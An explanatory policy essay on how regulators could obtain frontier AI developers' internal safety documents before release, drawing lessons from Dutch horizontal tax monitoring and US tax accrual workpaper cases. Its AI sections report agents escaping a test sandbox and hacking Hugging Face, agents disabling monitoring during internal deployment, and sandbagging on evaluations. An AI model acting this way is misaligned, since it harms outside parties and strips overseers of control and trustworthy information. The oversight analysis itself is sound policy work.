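# Regulators' access to AI developers' internal safety documents before release

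## What the documents are and why regulators lack them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write internal safety documents to inform their own decisions. In them, staff record the risks they find in a model, what it can do in fields such as biology and hacking, how well its safeguards held up under attack, and why the company's leaders chose to go ahead. The public usually sees a shorter version at about the time of release, when the model becomes available outside the company.

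Regulators, like the public, often don't see developers' internal safety documents before release. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, impose penalties or restrict a product, and it can use that power well only if it knows what the developer knows early enough to affect decisions. Other fields have worked on this problem for longer. Some tax authorities, for instance, use cooperative compliance, in which a firm discloses more than the law requires, and earlier, in return for early certainty about its tax and lighter checks.

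The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are government testing institutes, not regulators. They test models by agreement with developers. They may learn a good deal about a model, but they cannot fine its developer or block its release.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's Astra is a convenient example because the company published dated notes on it before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in the life of a model. In research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that tightly limit what it can reach. In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work. External deployment is its release. A safety review has to come before each move to the next stage, and the reviewers need documents to review.

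OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names most of these documents. Before deployment, staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities and compile a Capabilities Report, which contains the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. A model that crosses a capability threshold also has a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and the known weaknesses of the analysis.

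Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. Leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. OpenAI commits to keeping a record of the reports the group received, its decision and its reasoning. This record is the closest equivalent to minutes of the release decision, and it may be the most useful document for a regulator, who could learn from it whether the group had doubts.

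Two posts mark Astra's passage through this process. On 18 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had run additional evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet it: given suitable tools, the model could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with little human direction. A regulator with a right to the test results as they came in could have followed that change while it happened. (The framework itself was also moving. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a new version in August.)

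A newer kind of document, the safety case, combines the others into one argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues define it in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) as an organized argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. It has four parts: objectives (such as a maximum yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Besides presenting good test results, the writer has to explain to a reader who initially assumes the system is unsafe why those results are sufficient. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide.

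A safety case also differs from a safety framework such as OpenAI's. A framework is a policy for all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. The writer of a safety case must justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the company kept to them. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Critics think they can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. OpenAI is still some way from producing a full safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star", but argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

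Finally, the incident log can record behaviour that monitors flagged, what staff did about it, and what they found when they investigated.

### The public version and the record behind it

Anthropic has several layers of records on Claude Opus 4.6. It determined that the model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. In the system card, the public document that a developer issues with a new model, it conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore wrote a separate Sabotage Risk Report on the model. In February 2026 it published what it called the "external-facing version" of that report (Anthropic, 2026), which implies that it kept another version internal.

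An older entry in the same policy log gives a better idea of what such an internal version can contain. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to get a model's best performance. The missing techniques included taking the best of several attempts and having the model reason step by step. Without them, a model can look less capable than it is. The company added that its internal Capability Report disclosed these limitations and that it thought the risk of serious underestimation was low. Readers of the log cannot tell which evaluations were affected, how much the scores might have changed, or how the company concluded that the risk was low. An official would need those details to decide whether to believe the conclusion.

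Anthropic has since formalized the layers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its released models and some internal ones. At least 200 employees receive the final text without redactions, staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version, and the public version may omit material for legal, intellectual property, public safety or privacy reasons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report, also see the internal feedback on it, including criticism of its methods. They pass the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Outside reviewers sometimes get a nearly complete copy. The procedure does not list regulators as recipients, though Anthropic says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that go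 beyond the policy.

Some of this redaction is clearly sensible, since a full account of how testers beat a safeguard would help attackers. That is a reason not to publish the account, but a much weaker reason not to share it confidentially with a public authority that can keep it secure.

### Why access to the model is not enough

A regulator might hope to do without the documents by testing the model, or by asking a testing institute to do so. Testing can turn up faults the developer missed, and no file contains what nobody noticed. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control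 only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, a risk assessment from that week would have been no warning at all. (The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs. Raw logs might have held those signs where a summary would not.)

Still, a tester sees only the behaviour of the version of the model that the developer supplies. OpenAI itself treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real use. And much of what a regulator wants to know is about the company, such as which tests staff ran and then dropped, what they knew when they went ahead, and who objected.

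In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside review by four assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes in full. One claim is that training did not incentivize models to subvert their developers' intentions, and another is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Both are about the past, and nobody can settle them by questioning the finished model. So the assessors will get much more than the model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training and evaluation data, technical documentation and conversations with the engineers responsible, as each evaluation requires.

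### How a regulator could get them

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues made an early and fairly detailed proposal for what developers should report to governments. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, including those of current and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive risk assessments from before and after deployment, accounts of safeguards, and incident reports. The incident reports would include "near misses", where harm did not occur, and occasions when a developer's own procedures failed or went unused. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which would give them a reason to join.

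Kolt and colleagues also say a government recipient needs secure handling of information, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They list the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor as key recipients. The institutes do not have enough legal authority, at least, which is an argument for sending the documents to more than one body.

Access can take five forms, which differ mostly in who chooses the contents.

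- Published summary. The developer decides what goes in, as with a system card, and the regulator reads it along with everyone else.
- Routine submission. The law, or a code the developer has signed, sets the schedule and the subject, and the developer writes the text. The Model Report that signatories of the EU Code of Practice give to the AI Office is one example. California's SB 53 provides another: large developers must file confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, object that these are summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and that the state has no independent way to check them.
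- Answer to a formal demand. Here the regulator chooses, but it has to know what to ask for. California's Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's complaint records that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case.
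- Inspection on the developer's premises. The regulator's staff look for themselves. US nuclear plants, Kwon and Casper note, have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.
- Review by a third party who reports to the regulator. An outside expert reads the files and passes on the findings. The November agreements at OpenAI have something like the necessary depth but a different audience: Apollo will publish its reports, and OpenAI may first request redactions of confidential information.

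### Why "before release" can be too late

After release, a regulator can still fine a developer or order changes, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model. This is the usual argument for seeing the documents early, but it assumes that the danger begins at release, which is no longer a safe assumption for the most capable models.

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. Such systems often have fewer safeguards than a customer version would. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read proprietary code, change experimental code and launch training runs. One of the two models behind the 2026 Hugging Face attack was unreleased and still in testing, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.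 California's complaint against OpenAI also cites an October report by the company that agents in internal deployment had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Developers' own rules already reflect some of this. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. The model may have been in use for weeks before the analysis is published.

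The law is further behind. Kwon and Casper read four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill. They found three gaps in all four, to differing degrees.

The first gap is in which models the laws cover. In the federal bill, to "deploy" a model means to release it outside the developer's custody, so the ban on non-compliant deployment does not apply to a model that never leaves it. The two state laws cover internal use by requiring developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The EU Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and exempts only those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most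 internal models once a developer connects them to tools and infrastructure, though nobody has tested the boundary.

One-off assessments are also a problem because an internal model can change every day, whereas each version of a released product gives the regulator a natural moment to check. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal model that the developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be substantially more capable, but the developer would not have to disclose anything new if it had judged each change too small to matter. The state laws require quarterly summaries, and the EU Code ties reassessment to material changes in capability, which fits the problem better, but in both cases the developer judges what counts as material.

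The third gap, information asymmetry, seems the hardest to close. Regulators can learn about a released model from user complaints, press coverage and outside research, which generally do not exist for an internal one. A regulator with the power to demand an internal model's code, data or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may never use that power because it does not know the model exists. New York's registration rule identifies developers but not their internal systems. In the EU, the detailed Model Report is due when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's processes.

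Kwon and Casper worked from legal texts, before there was much enforcement to study, and they admit that the remedies have drawbacks. Rules that apply too early in development would burden ordinary research, and files held by governments can leak. California's case is an early test of their third point, and on the whole it supports them. The state did use its power to demand information about unreleased models, but only in October, three months after the agents had broken into another company.

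## Dutch tax supervision and the exchange of disclosure for certainty

Tax authorities usually learn about a company's affairs by asking after the event, much as California did with OpenAI. The company files a return with the limited information the law requires and pays what it believes it owes. The authority can then question the return, demand more information and correct the bill, sometimes years later. *Cooperative compliance initiatives as a preventative mechanism* (Quiñones, Mosquera Valderrama and Huiskers-Stoop, 2022) notes that a company under this system has no incentive to volunteer more than the minimum.

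In an invented example, a company spends €10 million on reorganizing a foreign subsidiary and isn't sure whether it may deduct the cost from its taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25%, the deduction would save it €2.5 million. The company's tax director thinks there is a 30% chance that an inspector will examine the deduction and, if one does, a 40% chance that the company will lose the argument. If the company takes the deduction without drawing attention to it, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × €2.5 million, or €0.3 million. If it points the deduction out, an inspector will certainly examine it, and the expected loss rises to 0.4 × €2.5 million, or €1 million. Leaving aside interest and penalties, the company therefore expects to lose €0.7 million less by keeping quiet.

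If the company stays silent, though, it may have to live with a possible €2.5 million bill for years, and the authority has to hunt for the deduction and cannot give an early opinion on it. *Tax supervision* (Stevens, Pheijffer and colleagues, 2012), an evaluation for the Dutch government, reports that business representatives also complained to officials about tax supervision in meetings in 2004. They said that the officials worked from distrust, that audits were slow and opaque, and that audits found little because large companies already had thorough internal controls.

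### How horizontal monitoring works

In 2005 the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration began a pilot with 20 very large businesses, most of them publicly listed. It called the approach horizontal monitoring, in contrast to the "vertical" supervision of audits and penalties. Horizontal monitoring is a form of cooperative compliance, in which businesses disclose information to the tax authority in exchange for certainty about their taxes.

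Either the company or the tax authority can propose the arrangement. The authority updates its profile of the company, and the two then meet to discuss what each expects and how senior management regards tax. Officials next carry out a "compliance scan" to judge whether the company is willing and able to file acceptable returns. The two sides also try to settle as many old disputes as they can so they can work on current questions.

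They then sign a compliance agreement. The company promises to maintain controls and audits that lead to acceptable returns, meaning returns that follow the law and contain no material errors. It also promises to submit, as soon as possible, any tax position the authority might disagree with, and to answer requests for information quickly and completely. The authority promises to discuss the position, give its opinion as soon as possible and settle the return soon after the company files it. The agreement contains no fixed response times. Both sides keep all their legal rights and duties, so the authority can still impose penalties and the company can still go to court.

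After signing, the company analyses and improves its tax control framework, the internal system it uses to find, record and control its tax risks. The authority adjusts its supervision to how well that system works. In 2006 the government said the agreements were for companies whose frameworks were already in order. Later the authority also accepted companies that were still working towards that.

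The authority deliberately set no template or minimum requirements for these frameworks. Officials were supposed to follow an "onion-skin model", relying first on the company's own controls, then on its internal audits, then on its external auditor's work, and examining only what was left. They could ask for relevant parts of the auditor's file. In principle, though, they had no access to the files of the company's tax advisers, so some of the most candid documents stayed private.

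Under this system, the company's framework flags the doubtful deduction of the €10 million cost in March, before the return is due. The company sends the inspector the facts, the amount and its reading of the law. In this example, the inspector replies within six weeks. If the inspector agrees, the company takes the deduction and can rely on that agreement, provided it described the facts correctly. If the inspector disagrees, the company can pay the €2.5 million, or claim the deduction openly and let a court decide.

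An honest disagreement of this kind does not end the agreement. But in 2010, after questions in parliament about two banks and VAT avoidance, the finance minister said that a company would lose the basis for its agreement if it used aggressive tax structures and was not fully open about them.

On this one deduction, the company is worse off than if it had kept quiet, because it has given up a 70% chance that nobody would check. The benefit of disclosure has to come from elsewhere. Esther Huiskers-Stoop, in her 2015 doctoral thesis on horizontal monitoring, describes that benefit as certainty in advance and, in principle, an end to time-consuming audits, sanctions and prosecution afterwards.

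The price also depends on how likely the authority is to find the deduction anyway. If the chance of an examination were 90%, silence would be worth only €0.1 million. This may be part of why the scheme suited very large businesses, which the authority already followed individually. Voluntary disclosure therefore depends on the authority's ability to find things out on its own.

### How trust came to rest on controls

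The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, took up the idea in 2008. Its forum of tax administrations was looking for ways to deal with aggressive tax planning and the advisers who promote it. As Quiñones and colleagues recount, the OECD argued that a tax authority has to understand a company's activities to judge its risks, and needs information from the company to do this. It recommended an "enhanced relationship", in which companies would voluntarily exchange openness for earlier certainty and fewer later audits.

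In 2013, after reviewing how countries had fared with such relationships, the OECD renamed the approach "co-operative compliance". *Co-operative Compliance* argued that the new term was a better description because the approach used cooperation to achieve compliance, defined as payment of the right amount of tax at the right time. More importantly, it emphasized that a company's tax control framework could give the tax authority an objective basis for trust.

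The OECD asked companies to have a reliable control framework and to be willing to disclose the uncertain tax positions they identify through it. Both are needed because a company with excellent controls can still keep its doubtful deductions to itself, and an honest company with poor controls may not know that it has anything to disclose. In 2016 the OECD followed up with guidance on what makes a good framework and on sharing information about how the framework operates and the positions identified through it.

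Dutch thinking moved in the same direction. In its 2005 letter announcing the pilot, the government spoke of mutual trust, but by 2012 the Stevens committee had called trust on its own "too weak a basis" and asked for "justifiable trust". Justified trust, as most later writers call it, rests on evidence of a company's controls and conduct, not on its assurances. The tax authority accepts returns with little checking because it has seen how the company prepares them, and it occasionally audits a few to see whether its confidence is deserved.

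The quality of that evidence is hard to judge without a common standard for auditing companies' frameworks. The Global Tax Policy Center at Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU GTPC), which worked on the question with more than 200 people from 25 countries, thinks it highly desirable that a company have an effective framework before it joins. But when it wrote *Cooperative Compliance*, a policy brief on the project, the center was still only planning to approach accounting bodies about an external auditing standard. This was after 2021, more than fifteen years after the Dutch pilot began. Until there is a common standard, each tax authority has to decide for itself what a good framework looks like, and a company cannot be sure that two inspectors would agree.

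An authority that trusts some companies also needs a plan for the rest. In what scholars call responsive regulation, the regulator matches its response to how a firm behaves. Scholars often draw this as an enforcement pyramid. Advice and persuasion, which the regulator tries first and uses most, form the base. Warnings and then penalties sit above them, and the harshest measures, such as prosecution, are at the top. The regulator moves up when a firm resists and back down when it cooperates. Persuasion works better when firms believe the regulator is able and willing to escalate.

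Quiñones and colleagues list responsive regulation among the features that separate cooperative compliance from traditional supervision. The Dutch budget for 2009 described the idea as "trust when possible, repression when necessary", and the Stevens committee considered horizontal monitoring impossible without vertical supervision behind it. The OECD's *Building trust, improving transparency and communication* describes a Chilean pilot scheme that uses a small version of the enforcement pyramid. When officials find an inconsistency in a participating company's information, they talk to the company first and open an audit only if that fails to correct it.

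Some evidence supports matching audits to risk. The OECD cites a study of 15,514 firms in 54 countries, which found less tax avoidance where authorities chose their audits by risk. This finding is a correlation, and the study examined audit selection in general, not cooperative compliance.

### What the Dutch evaluations could measure

The state secretary for finance appointed the Stevens committee in November 2011. One of its five members worked at the tax administration as well as at a university, so it was not entirely an outside body. The committee read policy documents, held round-table discussions with companies, advisers, academics and officials, and interviewed other Dutch supervisors. It also received 55 responses to an internet consultation, over half of them from accountants and tax advisers. More than 60% of about 3,500 tax staff took part in its staff survey.

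Companies liked horizontal monitoring. In a 2011 survey by the authority, 84% of the very large businesses that responded viewed it favourably, 15% were neutral and 1% disliked it. Among medium-sized businesses, 76% were favourable. They valued having a regular contact and getting quick answers, though some complained that the authority's specialist "knowledge groups" slowed things down. The authority's staff were less sure, and in its 2010 survey of them about a third were neutral or negative about approaching taxpayers on the basis of trust.

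It was much easier to get companies into discussions than to reach the stage where the authority could rely on their controls. The committee reproduced the authority's own count for 31 March 2012:

| Position reached | Very large businesses | Medium-sized businesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Horizontal monitoring judged feasible | 768 | 2,497 |
| Horizontal monitoring judged not feasible | 214 | 1,939 |
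| Authority had insight into the design of the company's controls | 484 | 1,100 |
| Authority had insight into how the controls performed | 238 | 479 |
| Authority had adjusted its supervision | 190 | 349 |
| Agreement signed | 177 | 954 |

The relevant group included about 1,300 very large businesses and about 10,100 medium-sized ones. Among the medium-sized businesses, far more had signed an agreement than had received the lighter supervision meant to follow. The committee noticed that companies tended to stall once they had to show how their controls worked. By then they already had a named contact and access to early discussions, probably the benefits they most wanted, so they had little reason to spend money on better controls. The OECD later warned that a tax authority in this position can invest heavily in service and never receive the information that would justify the cost.

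Some of the committee's figures suggest that the scheme may have made companies more compliant. In 2010 and 2011 the authority had to estimate the tax bills of fewer than 2% of participants, compared with 4% of other companies, so participants probably filed on time more often. Their payment record was about twice as good. About 5% filed objections to their corporate tax assessments, compared with about 7% of other companies.

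None of these figures can show that the scheme was the cause. Several people told the committee that the authority had begun with companies that were already compliant, and such companies would presumably have filed and paid on time anyway. The authority had not measured compliance before it started and had no control group. It had begun auditing a random sample of returns from small businesses in the scheme, which joined through their accountants or tax advisers, and found 38 of the first 45 acceptable. The share was lower among returns from outside the scheme, but the committee rightly thought 45 audits too few for firm conclusions.

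It was also unclear whether companies paid more tax, and the committee said it lacked the figures to reach a conclusion. The authority estimated the tax it lost through incorrect returns from individuals and small businesses, but not from medium-sized or very large businesses. Most of the people the committee consulted did not expect revenue to fall, and a fair number expected it to rise. These were opinions, and many of the people who held them had an interest in the scheme.

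Horizontal monitoring was also supposed to free officials to pursue less cooperative taxpayers, but the authority kept no record of the hours it spent on companies at each stage. Participants in the round tables generally thought it had not saved time, because early discussions take a lot of time themselves. Officials also made almost no use of the external auditors' work, although the onion-skin model depended on it. Meanwhile, the number of full tax audits of very large businesses fell from 1,100 in 2008 to 500 in 2011, and the authority did not know whether it was missing more errors.

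The committee still endorsed the idea and recommended developing it, especially for very large businesses. According to the Tax and Customs Administration's *Summary of the ‘Tax supervision’ report*, the committee concluded that very large businesses' controls offered enough assurance, but that those of medium-sized businesses did not. It also thought the authority had extended the scheme too quickly. The authority had opened it to all medium-sized businesses at the end of 2009 without separately evaluating the pilot among them. By 2012 the authority was considering correcting this by moving the larger medium-sized businesses into one group with the very large ones and leaving the rest to the small-business scheme.

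Later evidence is more favourable but not much more precise. A 2016 law requires the Dutch government to evaluate its policies periodically, and the finance ministry commissioned a broad study of tax supervision. It covered the four largest taxes and all taxpayers from private individuals to large companies, according to a document published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. Panteia's *Evaluatie toezicht belastingdienst* found that measures to prevent errors have an effect and can contribute to compliance. In a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the government reported that closer contact with large companies, including through horizontal monitoring, was working. This is the government's own account of a study in which horizontal monitoring was one item among many, and it gives no estimate of the additional tax collected.

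The Dutch were not unusual in this. WU GTPC found that many governments mainly measured how smoothly their programmes ran, which is weak evidence of whether companies complied. It suggested comparing large companies inside a programme with those outside. That would help, but if more honest companies are more likely to join, the comparison will make the programme look more effective than it is.

Large companies elsewhere have also been less enthusiastic than the Dutch survey might suggest. Businesses at the OECD's regional round tables considered cooperative compliance desirable, but in every region multinationals ranked setting up such programmes between 19th and 21st out of 25 possible ways to make tax more certain. The OECD thinks this may be because a programme needs some trust before it can start. Another possible reason is that companies like the idea but would rather have clearer rules.

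### Objections and replies

Equal treatment was contentious in the Netherlands before horizontal monitoring began. The tax authority had made an unlawful deal with residents of a mobile home park in Maastricht about how to assess their profits. The uproar led to stricter rules and to the 2004 letter in which the government proposed exploring horizontal monitoring. Critics then worried that large companies would get similar favours. Participants get faster answers and easier access to officials. Some people, including some within the authority, told the Stevens committee that inspectors would accept a loss on old disputes to get an agreement signed.

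The government replied that the same tax law applies to everyone. From 2010 the authority's guidance prescribed a standard agreement and allowed departures from it only in very exceptional circumstances. It also barred agreements from defining terms such as an acceptable return or an arguable position. The committee accepted this, and added that inspectors had always treated companies differently depending on how much they trusted them, but now at least did so openly.

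This seems a good answer about the rules themselves but a weaker one about how officials apply them. The committee found no solid evidence of favourable settlements, but it could not rule them out, because checking would have meant opening confidential case files. A company that the authority refused to admit could not appeal, and the committee saw no need for a right of appeal. WU GTPC partly disagrees, since it recommends public entry criteria and includes opportunities for appeal among the things a country's legislation should cover.

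Another worry is that officials who work closely with a company for years will adopt its point of view. The authority called this the "risk of attachment" in its staff guide and told staff to remain able to form an objective opinion. The same inspector may be both the company's partner under the agreement and the official who decides its tax, and several people told the committee they doubted inspectors could always separate the two roles. The committee thought commercial interests might partly explain these doubts, but it still wanted officials to make clear which role they were acting in.

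Occasional audits, which the authority called "reality checks", are a better safeguard than a warning in a guide because they can reveal an inspector who has become too trusting. The committee could not find out how many the authority had carried out on large and medium-sized companies, or what the audits had shown. A close relationship can also work against the company. Some participants feared that inspectors would treat a legitimate legal argument as a breach of good relations and press the company to drop it.

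Companies can also disclose selectively. Suppose the invented company has five doubtful deductions and tells the inspector only about the four it expects to win. It looks open, so its audits become lighter, and the fifth deduction is safer than it would have been under the old system. Quiñones and colleagues concede that cooperative compliance reduces the gap between what a company knows and what the authority knows but doesn't close it. They recommend safeguards against selective disclosure, though none can remove the temptation.

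The tax control framework is the most useful of these safeguards because it gives officials records to compare with the company's disclosures. If the records list five doubtful positions and the company has disclosed only four, an inspector who examines them can ask about the missing one. But officials have to examine the records themselves, not just a description of the system, and do so often enough that the company expects omissions to be found. This brings back some of the auditing the scheme was meant to replace.

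The need for trust at the start is harder to avoid. The OECD observes that cooperative compliance can build trust but also requires some at the outset, and suggests that it may be better to treat it as an end point than a starting point. The Stevens committee described the same difficulty as a paradox. Each side wants the other to take the first risk. The company's risk is revealing a tax arrangement it is still considering, and the authority's is giving the company the benefits before the company's controls are fully working.

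Supporters reply that the two sides can start small. The Dutch began with 20 companies and added another 20 a year later. Quiñones and colleagues argue that where trust is low, an authority should first improve ordinary communication, then let successful exchanges gradually replace some of its vertical supervision. This advice is sensible, but following it takes years, and it works best with companies already inclined to cooperate. Companies with a lot to hide have less reason to join, and the authority still depends on its powers to investigate and punish them.

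## US tax workpapers and review before filing

Large US companies already keep written records of the kind of doubtful tax positions that the Dutch authority had to persuade companies to reveal. A publicly traded company must publish audited accounts that include a reserve for extra tax it may owe. To calculate the reserve, staff go through the debatable items on the tax return and estimate how each would fare if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) challenged it. Accountants call the records of this work tax accrual workpapers.

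Suppose the company with the doubtful deduction is American and has a 40% chance of owing another $2.5 million in tax. It multiplies the two and adds $1 million to its reserve. Textron, an aerospace and defence conglomerate, calculated its reserves this way, according to Judge Boudin (2009) in *United States of America v. Textron Inc. and Subsidiaries*. Its spreadsheets listed each debatable item, the amount in dispute and Textron's estimate, as a percentage, of the chance that the IRS would win. For some items the estimate was 100%. Published accounts normally give only the total reserve, so an outsider cannot tell which items the company expects to lose.

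Tax accrual workpapers are much like internal safety documents. In both, a company's experts write down where they think the company is weakest, so an official who read them would know where to look.

### What the courts decided

A federal statute lets the IRS summon any records that "may be relevant or material" to a tax inquiry. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the limits of this power in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984). In 1975 the IRS began a routine audit of Amerada Hess, an oil company. The IRS found $7,830 in questionable payments from a "special disbursement account", opened a criminal investigation, and summoned all of the Amerada files held by the company's auditor, Arthur Young. Amerada told Arthur Young to refuse.

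An appeals court tried to protect the workpapers. It feared that companies would hide things from their auditors if the IRS could obtain the auditors' files, and that investors would then get less reliable accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that an auditor who thought management was holding back could not give the accounts a clean opinion, and that responsible managers would not risk this to protect a doubtful tax position. It also refused to treat auditors like lawyers, because a lawyer is the client's advocate, while an auditor has a "public watchdog" function and owes ultimate allegiance to creditors and investors. The Court said Congress could protect the papers if they deserved it.

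Textron had a better argument than Arthur Young because its papers came from its own tax department, where lawyers had helped prepare them, while Arthur Young's were an auditor's papers. Textron claimed work-product protection, which generally lets a party withhold material prepared in anticipation of litigation.

The IRS had found that a Textron subsidiary took part in nine "listed transactions", deals of a type the IRS has publicly identified as tax avoidance. In each, the subsidiary bought equipment from a foreign utility or transit company and leased it back the same day. Such deals can be legitimate, but they can also move tax deductions from an organization that has no use for them to one that does. Textron had shown its spreadsheets to its auditor, Ernst & Young, but would not show them to the IRS.

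The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the IRS by three votes to two. Boudin wrote for the majority that Textron had prepared the papers to support its accounts, not to fight a lawsuit. As a practical matter, he added, Textron's return was more than 4,000 pages long, and the IRS had asked for the papers only after finding a type of deal that other taxpayers had abused. The two dissenting judges accused the majority of quietly changing the legal test. They argued that the court's earlier decisions protected a document if a company had written it because of the prospect of litigation, even if the company never meant to use it in court.

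Courts protect lawyers' preparations partly because lawyers would otherwise stop writing things down. Boudin saw no such danger in Textron's case, because securities law and auditing rules require companies to prepare accrual workpapers carefully whether or not the IRS can read them. An AI developer has much more choice about how candidly it writes a safety assessment, so Boudin's reasoning would not apply there without a rule on what the assessment must contain.

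The following year, the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, was more protective in a case about Dow Chemical. The government wanted three documents from Dow's auditor, Deloitte, for a dispute over the tax treatment of two partnerships. Two were Dow's own documents, a 1998 memorandum with a flow chart and a 2005 opinion by its outside lawyers. According to Dow's tax director, Deloitte had insisted on seeing both before it would give Dow's accounts a clean audit opinion. In *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP*, Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) held that Dow had not given up work-product protection by showing them to its auditor. Deloitte had written the third document, a 1993 draft memorandum about a meeting with Dow's staff and lawyers. The court sent the question of whether all of it deserved protection back to the trial judge, who had not read it.

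The trial judge had reasoned that an auditor is not a potential adversary of its client. In an opinion published by the Journal of Accountancy (2010), he contrasted the case with an earlier one in which MIT had shown papers to a defence audit agency. That agency was a potential adversary because it checked MIT's expense claims and could sue to recover overcharges. A safety regulator that can impose fines looks more like the defence agency than like an auditor such as Deloitte.

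Lawyers disagreed about what remained of the Textron ruling after Deloitte. The Supreme Court had declined to review Textron in May 2010, as Faegre Drinker's *The D.C. Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte* (2010) notes. Miller & Chevalier's *Textron Reconsidered* described the Deloitte decision as largely rejecting Textron, which seems too strong. Sentelle said the Textron dissenters had made a strong argument, but he treated Textron as a case about particular documents. The government had also conceded that Dow's two documents were work product, so his court did not have to decide whether spreadsheets like Textron's would qualify.

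### Why the IRS asks for less than it could

The IRS has long made little use of this power. Even before the Arthur Young ruling, its guidelines let examiners request an auditor's accrual workpapers only in "unusual circumstances". Examiners needed written approval from the head of the examination division and had to ask the company for the information first. The U.S. Supreme Court saw these limits as a response to accountants' concerns that such requests were intrusive. The IRS later called its approach a policy of restraint. It does not consider the policy to result from any legal privilege, according to *First Circuit Denies Work Product Protection to Tax Accrual*, a note on Textron by the law firm Perkins Coie.

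After Enron and other corporate scandals, the IRS loosened the policy. In 2002 it announced that it would seek accrual workpapers from companies that claimed benefits from listed transactions, though it would still not request them as a standard part of an audit (Tax Notes, *IRS Announces Change in Policy on Workpaper Requests*). A company with one such transaction would normally have to provide only the workpapers on that transaction, but a company with several, like Textron, would have to provide all its accrual workpapers for the year.

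The restraint never covered tax reconciliation workpapers, which show how a company got from the profit in its accounts to the income on its return. These are much less sensitive, and the IRS (2004) instructed examiners to request them routinely at the start of an audit. Its guidance also prevented companies from hiding ordinary records by storing them with the accrual workpapers.

In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a form on which large corporations list their uncertain tax positions when they file their returns. A company must list a position if it has recorded a reserve for it, or if it has recorded none because it expects to go to court. The company briefly describes each position and ranks the positions by size, but does not give the size of the reserve or its estimate of the odds. In the example, the IRS would learn that the company had deducted the cost of a reorganization and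 considered the deduction uncertain, but would not learn about the 40% or the $1 million.

For most companies, this short list replaces the full papers. In return for the list, the IRS also made two concessions in 2010, according to The Tax Adviser. It extended its restraint to documents that had lost their privilege only because an auditor inspected them, and it let companies black out information related to Schedule UTP in their reconciliation workpapers. The examiner therefore learns where to look without seeing the company's own assessment of how weak the position is. A regulator that doesn't know which of an AI developer's documents to demand could start with a similar list.

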